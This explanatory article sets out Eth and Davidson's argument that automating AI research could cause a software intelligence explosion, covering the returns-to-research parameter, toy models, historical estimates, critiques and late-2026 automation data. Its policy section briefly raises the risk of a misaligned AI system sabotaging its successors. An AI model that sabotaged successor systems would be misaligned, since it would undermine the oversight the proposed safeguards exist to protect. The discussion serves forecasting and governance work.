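# Eth and Davidson's Argument for a Software Intelligence Explosion

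## How AI research could speed itself up without more chips

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve AI faster and faster through better software alone, without new computer chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out the conditions for such an explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which they published in March 2025 with Forethought, a research group. They concluded that it was "at least decently likely" once AI could do all AI research, provided that people did not prevent it, but said they could not be confident either way. The mathematician I. J. Good had predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would bring on an "intelligence explosion", and Davidson discussed the software-only version in a 2023 report, calling it a "software-only singularity".

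Broadly, AI systems get better when developers use more compute or when researchers improve the software. Compute is the computing power available for training AI systems, running them and testing ideas. Eth and Davidson use "software" to mean everything that makes an AI system better apart from more or better chips. This includes the architecture of a neural network, the algorithm that trains it, methods of finding good data, the wording of prompts, and the "scaffolding" that lets a language model browse the web or work in a team with other models. Better software can improve efficiency, so that a new system does what an old one did with less compute, or capability, so that a system does something that earlier ones did badly or not at all. The line between the two is blurry, since a developer who learns to train a system with half the compute can use the saved compute to make the system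 larger and more capable.

Eth and Davidson assume that compute stops growing once AI takes over the research. They expect that in reality chips would keep arriving, which they think makes an explosion likelier than their analysis implies. They make the assumption to isolate the effect of software. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion tend to argue that hardware would slow it, because factories still have to be built however good AI is at designing chips. If the chips are fixed, any acceleration must come from software, and chip manufacture cannot slow it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and many colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, give the same reason for considering software first. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

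### The jump in research labour

The starting point is ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), the paper's term for AI systems that can do all the work of AI research and development. Such systems could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company.

Training a frontier system takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same chips can run many copies at once. Eth and Davidson estimated that for the systems of early 2025, the number was probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second. They expected it to reach many millions within a few years as training runs grew.

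Chan and colleagues reached a similar figure in September 2026 by a different method. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate roughly 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count that output as one researcher's daily work. Dividing 10^13 by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

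The 500,000 figure is the shaky part of this calculation. It measures how much the models wrote in a day, which may be far less than a system would have to write to match an expert. Eth and Davidson had already noted that if an early ASARA system needed thousands of seconds of thinking to equal one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They answer that the thinking time needed would fall as efficiency improved, and that systems that barely match people on the hardest research tasks would be well ahead of them on many others. That seems right, but it means the jump might be spread over some time after full automation instead of arriving on the first day.

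Eth and Davidson measure the pace of progress by the efficiency doubling time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves. They estimated it at about six months in 2025. The figure covers both training efficiency (how little compute it takes to train a system to a given level) and runtime efficiency (how little it takes to run the trained system). They suggest that the enlarged workforce could shorten the doubling time to a month or two. They introduce this guess with the words "We can only speculate" and don't calculate the new pace from the number of copies. Some of the speed-up would come before full automation. Once AI systems can do 95% of research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the last 5%, which then get twenty times as much human effort as before.

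A one-time increase in the research workforce would speed up progress, but progress would slow again as the easy discoveries ran out. Continued acceleration needs continued growth in research labour, and with a fixed stock of chips, that growth has to come from the research itself. Better software lets each AI researcher run on less computing power or do better work, so the same chips support more research, which produces still better software. Chan and colleagues estimate that even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply a fully automated workforce a hundredfold in months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

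### A toy model of the loop

Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly discoveries get harder to make. Eth and Davidson show this with a toy model in which research consists of writing papers. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month and never gets faster or better. The papers' only effect is that, once there are enough of them, the compute needed to run an AI researcher halves, so the same chips can run twice as many.

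The model starts with one AI researcher, who takes two months to write the two papers needed for the first doubling of efficiency. Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before. The second then needs 6 papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last because the work triples while the workforce only doubles. Eth and Davidson call this outcome a fizzle.

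Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Research still gets harder, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling takes 75% as long as the last.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (fizzle) | Months taken (fizzle) | Papers needed (explosion) | Months taken (explosion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
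| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.13 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.84 |

The months in the last column form an infinite geometric series that sums to 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8, so in the model, software becomes infinitely good eight months after full automation. This can't happen in reality, and Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress eventually, though they regard the distance to those limits as very uncertain. The model's useful result is the tipping point between acceleration and slowdown. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it needs more. At exactly twice, every doubling takes two months.

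### Returns to software research

To describe the real world, Eth and Davidson replace papers with research effort in general and reduce the question to one number, the returns to software research, or r. This is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work ever done in the field, doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles software twice, making it four times as good.

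The pace of the loop follows from this definition. Write A for the level of software and C for cumulative effort, so that A is proportional to C^r. For A to double, C must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each new doubling starts from a total that is 2^(1/r) times larger than the last one did, and so needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work. But software has doubled in the meantime, and the AI workforce with it, which halves the time that any amount of work takes. Each doubling therefore takes

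2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 this equals one and growth is exponential. Above r = 1 the doublings get shorter, and below it they get longer. The toy model's fizzle corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and its explosion to about 1.7.

Eth and Davidson give two examples in which software's first doubling after AI research is fully automated takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves roughly thirtyfold in under a year. They compare this, very loosely, with the yearly improvement in frontier AI when they wrote, including gains from new chips, so even a fizzle could begin with a year of progress at about the existing pace. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r never fell, there would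 be infinitely many doublings in under three months.

An r of exactly 1 would be a strange coincidence, though Eth and Davidson can imagine people producing something like it by adding barriers whenever progress felt too fast and removing them when it felt too slow.

The formula assumes that doubling the software doubles the research labour. This is clearly true of gains in runtime efficiency, because each AI researcher then needs half as much compute to run. For gains in capability, Eth and Davidson make it true by definition. They count an improvement as one doubling if it raises the research output of AI systems by as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition works well enough after full automation, but they admit that the unit is less clear before then. That is a difficulty because all existing data on r come from the earlier period.

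### The general growth equation

Economists who study innovation usually write the relation between effort and progress as a growth equation. Chan and colleagues use it to restate the argument:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is again the level of software, t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. E is effective research labour, from people or AI systems. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, for instance because some duplicate each other's work. The larger the exponent β (beta), the faster new ideas get harder to find as software improves. The equation leaves out limits from data and from compute for experiments.

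Under full automation on fixed chips, research labour is proportional to software, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate of software:

(1/A) dA/dt = k^λ A^(λ−β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Progress therefore accelerates when r, defined as λ/β, is greater than 1. The step E = kA relies on the same assumption about capability that Eth and Davidson make true by definition. Chan and colleagues, who measure capability by how little compute it takes to train a system to a given level, call the assumption "potentially questionable".

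Eth and Davidson's version is the case λ = 1, where dA/dt = A^(1−β) E. Collecting the A terms on one side and integrating over time gives A^β / β = C, where cumulative effort C is the running total of E. This assumes the count starts early enough for the initial level of software to be negligible. So A is proportional to C^(1/β), which is their definition with r = 1/β.

Changing λ affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but not the tipping point. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With r = 3, that is 79% as long when λ = 0.5, compared with 63% when λ = 1. So two researchers who agree on r and expect an explosion could still disagree a good deal about how abrupt it would be.

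### Reasons for this form, and a warning

All of this assumes that each doubling of cumulative effort produces the same number of software doublings, whether it comes early or late. Eth and Davidson give some theoretical reasons for this assumption in an appendix. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so steady progress takes ever more effort. Each idea tends to improve software by a percentage, so a steady stream of ideas produces exponential growth. And a field with many separate problems, whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, should show this relationship between effort and progress.

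Eth and Davidson also draw on the history of other technologies. In industries from shipbuilding to aerospace, the cost of an item falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles, a pattern known as the experience curve. This pattern has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. They see another parallel in economic growth over the twentieth century, when the number of researchers and income per person both grew exponentially, though income grew more slowly. A popular family of models, called semi-endogenous growth models, explains this with assumptions much like those behind r. AI looks similar so far, with efficiency, researchers and funding all growing roughly exponentially.

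Eth and Davidson say that this evidence is indirect. Experience curves track production, and they are usually explained by workers and firms learning by doing, which is not quite the same as research. Where effort and output have both grown at steady exponential rates, a constant r will fit the data whatever the actual relationship between them. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates of an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson think their formulation is more plausible than the main alternatives, but they specifically warn that a mistaken assumption here "could turn the analysis in this piece on its head".

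### How much of the research AI does in late 2026

The feedback loop is complete only when AI systems do all of the research, and in late 2026 they do not. In a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, "led" means that a person sets a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work from end to end, and people supervise, check and make the final decisions. In over 90% of the work, Claude had reached at least the next level down, collaborating with staff, and none of the work was fully autonomous. To produce these ratings, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude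 look into how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the level of automation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. OpenAI announced in early September that it had reached its milestone of an automated "research intern", and it wants an automated researcher by March 2028; 吕 reports that the weakest point is deciding what to work on, and that tasks of more than four hours need frequent human help. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that human attention had become the bottleneck there too, with AI agents working six interactive hours by August for every hour an employee worked. Even so, partial automation seems to be speeding up the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company's models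 were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with AI assistance tentatively responsible for 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative.

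## Eth and Davidson's case that returns exceed one

Nobody can yet observe r in a fully automated field, but r also applies to research done by people, so Eth and Davidson could estimate it from history. They needed measures of how fast AI software had been improving and how fast the research effort behind it had been growing.

### How fast software was improving

Efficiency is the easiest part of software progress to measure. A researcher picks a level of performance, such as a score on an image-recognition test, and works out how much compute each year's best system needed to reach it. Capability gains are much harder to measure. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting its GPT-3.5 model to hold a conversation and giving it a simple interface, and it isn't obvious how many "doublings" that should count as.

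Eth and Davidson collected the measurements available in early 2025. The main ones came from OpenAI and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They also used an informal analysis of the price of running language models by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

| What became more efficient | Measured by | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems | OpenAI | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
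| Running image-recognition systems | OpenAI | 2012–2017 | 15 months |
| Training image-recognition systems | Epoch | 2012–2022 | 9 months |
| Training language models | Epoch | 2012–2023 | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |
| Running language models (cost) | Andreessen Horowitz | from November 2021 | 3.6 months |

Rates of improvement in other fields varied widely. OpenAI found doubling times of four to six months for translation, four months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota, but these came from rougher analyses of shorter periods. A study of algorithms of all kinds found that on very large problems, close to half of the algorithm families had barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter had average doubling times of under a year. Eth and Davidson put the most weight on language models, which are the most likely basis for ASARA. Epoch's study of language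 models also used far more data than the other studies of AI, and its result falls near the middle of the range.

They settle on six months, midway between the two figures for language models, because those figures probably err in opposite directions. The eight-month figure is probably too slow, because it leaves out gains made after the main training run from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding. One such innovation often improves performance in a particular domain as much as using five times as much training compute would. The 3.6-month figure, which they round to four, is probably too fast, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins. Chan and colleagues now use 4.5 months for training efficiency, so six months was, if anything, too slow.

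Most of these data are about training, so applying the six months to running models as well requires a further assumption. OpenAI's two figures for image recognition were almost the same, but language models could be different. Research at DeepMind in 2022 found that the best way to use more training compute is to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. If a better algorithm lets a model Z times smaller do the same job, each word takes Z times less compute to produce. Training takes Z² times less compute, since the model needs Z times less data and each piece of data takes Z times less compute to process. Other techniques, such as storing the model's numbers at lower precision, mainly make the model more efficient to run. Eth and Davidson expect these differences to roughly balance out.

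### From a trend to a value of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and effort every 13, each doubling of effort comes with 13/9, or about 1.4, doublings of efficiency. The growth equation gives the same rule. If software grows at a steady rate g_A and research labour at a steady rate g_E, the proportional growth rate A^(−β) E^λ must stay constant, which requires βg_A = λg_E. Therefore

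r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

Most of Eth and Davidson's estimates come from a more careful version of this calculation by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*. For computer vision, these Epoch researchers measured effort by counting the people who had written a paper that covered both computer vision and deep learning, using OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Their only measure of output was the nine-month doubling time, and a single number isn't enough to fit the equation in the usual way. So they started with a very loose prior distribution for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. They then added random noise to the growth equation and updated the distribution on that one observation. This gave a median of 1.4 and a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4.

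They also used this method for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), satisfiability solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together) and linear programming (finding the best outcome under linear constraints). For chess they had much more data, with 255 measurements of the program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024, and could fit the equation directly.

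| Field | Growth in efficiency | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | r by simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | doubles every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubles every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.66 |
| Satisfiability solvers | doubles every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.51 |
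| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year | 0.8 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |

Four of the five central estimates are above one, and more than three quarters of the probability for computer vision is above one. But the two extreme values in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Erdil and colleagues inferred the high figure for satisfiability solvers instead of measuring the solvers' efficiency directly. They combined another study's conclusion that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law. The low figure for chess is based on the number of tests per day on Stockfish's testing platform, which is closer to a count of experiments than a measure of how many researchers were working.

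Simple division can also give badly wrong estimates, as it does for chess. Testing grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, so division gives 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. Division works well when both quantities grow at steady exponential rates, but Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Erdil and colleagues warn that their other estimates depend heavily on whom they count as a researcher, and that with one observation per field they can't check whether the equation fits.

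Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of the five areas. Satisfiability solvers and linear programming don't usually involve deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, and most of the chess algorithms didn't either. The reinforcement-learning figure measures how much data a system needs, not how much compute. They add that preliminary internal work at Epoch suggested r was at least as high for language models.

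They also make their own rough estimate for algorithms in general. In the study of algorithm families, the median family improved by 28% a year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold and the number of computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, or around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. They advise taking this with "an especially large grain of salt", and the chess result is a good reason to do so. Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, so values well above one would not be unusual for a computing technology. Those hardware figures are probably too high, because they include savings that came from mass production and factory experience rather than research.

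### From 1.4 to a range of 0.5 to 2

The computer-vision estimate covers only training efficiency. Eth and Davidson raise it to account for two things it leaves out, then lower it because past gains came while compute was growing.

Eth and Davidson first allow for gains from techniques applied after training, which multiply the gains from better training algorithms. They suggest that this could up to double r. They base that number on an informal estimate by Anthropic that such techniques were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as the 2.8-fold yearly gain from better algorithms. If the two sources contribute equally, software doubles twice as often for the same research effort.

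Eth and Davidson also allow up to a factor of two for new capabilities, but no measurement supports that figure. They argue that new capabilities have mattered more than efficiency. They write that most of AI's economic value over the previous decade came from systems doing new things, and that developers were more excited about GPT-4, which improved on GPT-3.5's capabilities, than about GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mainly cheaper and faster. This makes a higher r plausible but doesn't establish how much higher. Applying both factors in full would raise r from 1.4 to 5.6. Their more cautious best guess is that r is "perhaps" 1 to 4.

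They then roughly halve r, to a range of 0.5 to 2, because an estimate made while compute was growing may be too high for a world in which compute is fixed. The size of this reduction is also a judgement. They would lower the range further if progress turned out to need large experiments, and raise it if methods that need little compute, such as prompting and scaffolding, could deliver most of the gains.

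Only the starting number is measured, and each of the three later adjustments is large enough to change the answer. Halving 1.4 without raising it first gives 0.7, which is below one, so progress would fizzle out. The case for an explosion with a fixed supply of chips therefore depends on the upward adjustments being real and fairly large.

### The forecast and what follows from it

Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that compute stays fixed once ASARA exists and that people don't hold the process back. They give the numbers only in a footnote because they don't want readers to anchor on them. A range of 0.5 to 2 is centred on 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it suggests roughly even odds. If an explosion did happen, software might soon be doubling every few days.

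An explosion can also continue only while software has room to improve. At the physical limit of what fixed chips can do, further research achieves nothing and r is zero, so r must eventually fall below one. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this to happen just above human level. They argue that people are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth intelligent enough to do science. They add that human abilities vary widely and that societies keep gaining from larger populations and more specialisation.

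They also compare the compute used to train an AI system with the compute a person uses to learn. A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so growing into a productive adult takes around 10^24 operations. The largest AI training runs of early 2025 used close to 10^26, and Eth and Davidson expect ASARA to need much more. If the brain estimate is roughly right, training could become at least a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning. The sooner ASARA arrives, the more of these efficiency gains will remain to be made, which makes an explosion more likely.

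In the earlier example of a fizzle, with r = 0.7, the thirtyfold gain in the first year amounts to nearly five doublings. Eth and Davidson guess that software was doubling four times a year in early 2025, counting capability gains, while the compute behind leading systems grew fourfold, which adds two doublings for a total of six. Even with a first doubling in three days and an r of 0.9, the first year would bring about five years of progress at that combined pace, the second about one and a half, and the third about one. That is quick but well short of an explosion, and it means that freezing the supply of chips when AI took over the research would not by itself pause progress.

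Eth and Davidson offer their policy ideas as a starting point that companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require. Companies would measure their software progress and report it to trusted outsiders. They would test how much AI research a new system could automate, both before training it and before deploying it. They would also commit not to exceed some pace of progress, such as five times the recent pace, unless they had strong information security, safeguards against a misaligned system sabotaging its successors, and outside approval of major decisions. Whistleblower protections would support these measures. Rules based on compute would need additions, since fast software progress would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues were asking policymakers to consider making reporting on software progress mandatory and to develop ways to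 limit the pace themselves.

### How large an explosion might be

A value of r above one implies that progress would accelerate, but it doesn't determine how much progress would follow. Davidson and Tom Houlden addressed that question in a sequel, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which Forethought published in August 2025. They simulate progress after full automation, again with fixed compute. The outcome depends mainly on three parameters: the initial speed-up, the value of r, and the distance to the limits of software.

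For the initial speed-up, they define ASARA as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the research labour. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers answered a question about such a change, and their answers imply that software progress would be about 10 times faster. Their answers about each source of speed-up separately imply 28 times faster. A simple economic model gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easy discoveries.

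For r, they start from the same 1.4 and set out each adjustment.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1.4 | Epoch's estimate for computer vision |
| Training gains also make AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments (1.7) and studies of human productivity (2.5) |
| Gains after training | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
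| No new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Ratio of Epoch's and OpenAI's doubling times for image recognition |
| Returns worsen by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Assumed steady decline towards the limits |

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the median of 1.2, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Their approach is more transparent than the 2025 paper's jump from one range to another, and it shows how much the result depends on doubling r to adjust for capability. Without that doubling, r would be below 0.9 even before the last deduction. They also estimate r from running costs alone, which avoids converting capabilities into numbers of researchers, and get about 1 to 2. But they don't apply the deductions for fixed compute to that estimate. Multiplying it by 0.75 and 9/16, as in the table, would reduce it to roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

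The distance to the limits is the most uncertain parameter. Eth and Davidson assume that training ASARA takes 10^28 operations, about 10,000 times as many as a human lifetime of learning, and widen this gap to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They then list ways learning could be more efficient than it is in people. For example, the brain receives little data for its size, and much of what a person learns has nothing to do with AI research. These possible gains add up to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but they lower the top figure to 10 because some gains may overlap. Together with the gap to human learning, this makes 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

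In the Forethought model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. An r that starts at 1.2 therefore drops to 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress slows from then on. A fourth, less important parameter sets how much researchers gain from working in parallel, which determines how abruptly the pace changes. With r at 2.5 and typical values for the other parameters, the pace of progress doubles about once for every five doublings of software.

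Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. More than three years of AI progress happened within one year in about 60% of runs, and more than ten years in about 20%. A "year of AI progress" means a year of overall progress at recent rates, from chips and software together. They assume that half of that progress came from software, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. Three years is about the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

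This 60% is a separate estimate from the earlier 30% to 60%, because a large initial speed-up can fit three years of progress into one even in a fizzle. Fitting ten years into one is harder because r has to stay high over a long distance. Davidson and Houlden also let AI assistance build up gradually before full automation, and raised r and the distance to the limits to match the earlier start. With these changes, the chance of ten years in one rose to 32%, while the chance of three years barely changed.

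## Whether the historical data can show that returns exceed one

Eth and Davidson based their range for r on a single measurement, from computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the estimate at Epoch AI for three fields, including language models. Their central values were above one in all three, but they concluded that the data were too poor to establish whether r exceeds one. Much of the argument about r is now over whether the estimates are too high or too low.

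### Two methods, two answers

Ho and Whitfill's first method is close to the one Erdil and colleagues used, and it measures research effort by the number of papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above one.

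Their second method measures effort from OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. If everything grows at a steady rate, r is again the growth of software divided by the growth of research inputs, but the inputs are now a weighted average:

r = g_A / (ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L)

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of software, compute and staff. The weight ε is the percentage by which effective research input rises when compute rises by 1%. Ho and Whitfill put software growth at 1.1, compute growth at 1.3 and staff growth at 0.85. These are continuous rates, so 1.1 means that software improves about threefold a year. For ε they rely on a standard result in economics, that in a competitive market an input's weight equals its share of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share 59%. A fuller accounting raises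 it to about 75%, and they settle on 0.67. If the weights add up to one, as the formula assumes,

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Any share between 59% and 75% gives an r between 0.93 and 0.99. For language models, r is therefore about 1.9 when estimated from papers and slightly less than one when estimated from company inputs. Dividing by staff growth alone would give 1.3, and counting compute as an input lowers that to just below one. The estimate of 0.96 applies when staff and compute grow together, and it does not include the threefold cut that Ho and Whitfill make for scarce compute.

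The growth rate of software is no better known than the growth rate of effort. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects published estimates for language models, and the error bars on those estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The threefold figure comes from a model that makes the clearly false assumption that every developer has equally good software at any given date. Epoch AI's best guess, including gains after the main training run, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The formula above gives very different answers for these rates when the other inputs stay the same.

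| Software improvement per year | r from OpenAI's inputs |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 |

Epoch AI credits Eth and Davidson with pointing out that threefold is too low an estimate of yearly software improvement, and expects the correction to raise r "several-fold". Going from threefold to tenfold would only roughly double r, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly improvement. Epoch AI is also unsure whether software improved this fast before the recent rise of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run. If it didn't, the tenfold rate can't just replace the threefold rate in estimates that use many years of papers.

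### What counts as effort

Researchers who improve language models borrow ideas from other fields. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by work in computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute likewise leaves out the academics whose ideas it uses. Such omissions bias r only if the missing effort grew at a different rate. Ho and Whitfill think academia probably grew more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r. For example, if half the relevant effort came from academia and grew half as fast as OpenAI's, r would rise from 0.96 to about 1.3. But they also say that ideas from outside the large companies may be much less useful, because they may not work at the scale of a frontier system.

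Paper counts may instead make r too high, because many AI researchers train models at companies and publish little. If their work grew faster than the literature, the counts understate the growth of effort. Consistent with this, r falls from 1.9 to 1.3 when effort is measured by the size of OpenAI's staff instead of by papers, but one fast-growing company may not represent the whole field.

### What counts as better software

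The estimates use training efficiency, while the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on runtime efficiency. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody knows whether research has similar returns for both. Runtime efficiency may be improving faster, since the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen roughly 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, although cheaper hardware explains part of the fall. If the same researchers produced those gains, r for runtime efficiency would be higher than the published estimates.

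Better training efficiency helps mainly by making each AI researcher more capable. To count this, Ho and Whitfill let the effective number of researchers be proportional to A^c, where A is the level of software and c is an unknown constant. Putting A^c into the growth equation in place of A changes the condition for acceleration from r > 1 to

c × r > 1

The usual calculation sets c to 1. Davidson and Houlden double r to account for capability, which amounts to setting c to 2 and would turn 0.96 into 1.9. If c were 0.5, even an r of 1.9 would be reduced to just under one.

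There are arguments for raising r and for lowering it. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little, so a gain in intelligence may be worth far more than a gain in numbers. Chan and colleagues similarly doubt that any number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius. But if intelligence is what matters, progress should also be measured by it, and Ho and Whitfill think intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r. They have almost no data on how intelligence converts into research output, and this uncertainty alone could change the conclusion about whether progress accelerates.

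The estimates also leave out most gains from post-training, and Eth and Davidson had raised r to account for these. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced a gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. This supports an upward adjustment in principle, but the size of the adjustment is still a guess because developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to estimate a trend.

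### Progress that depended on growing compute

Eth and Davidson roughly halved r because the historical data come from years when compute was growing. Epoch's estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled every eight months came from a study that put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

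They took a small Transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

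Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the Transformer at one level of performance and 29 times as much at a better level. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and changes that help equally at every scale add a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the first two factors, which depend on scale, account for 88% of its logarithm.

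This can badly distort measurements of progress. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of modern Transformer every year, with more compute each time and no new ideas. Its software seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a standard Transformer. An estimate of r based on the 63% would count gains from buying chips as gains from research.

However, this doesn't mean that 88% of progress would disappear if compute were fixed. A researcher with a large, fixed stock of chips who invented the Transformer would immediately get its full benefit at that scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, switching to the Transformer already gave about a 77-fold gain at the compute levels of 2017, when it appeared. If compute had stayed fixed, that gain would not have grown, and researchers might also have missed ideas that only work at larger scales.

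Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithms might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve r and could "very plausibly block" an explosion. Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives about 0.6 to 0.95, all below one. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a similar deduction, the 9/16 for a fixed scale of hardware, so halving it too would largely count the same problem twice.

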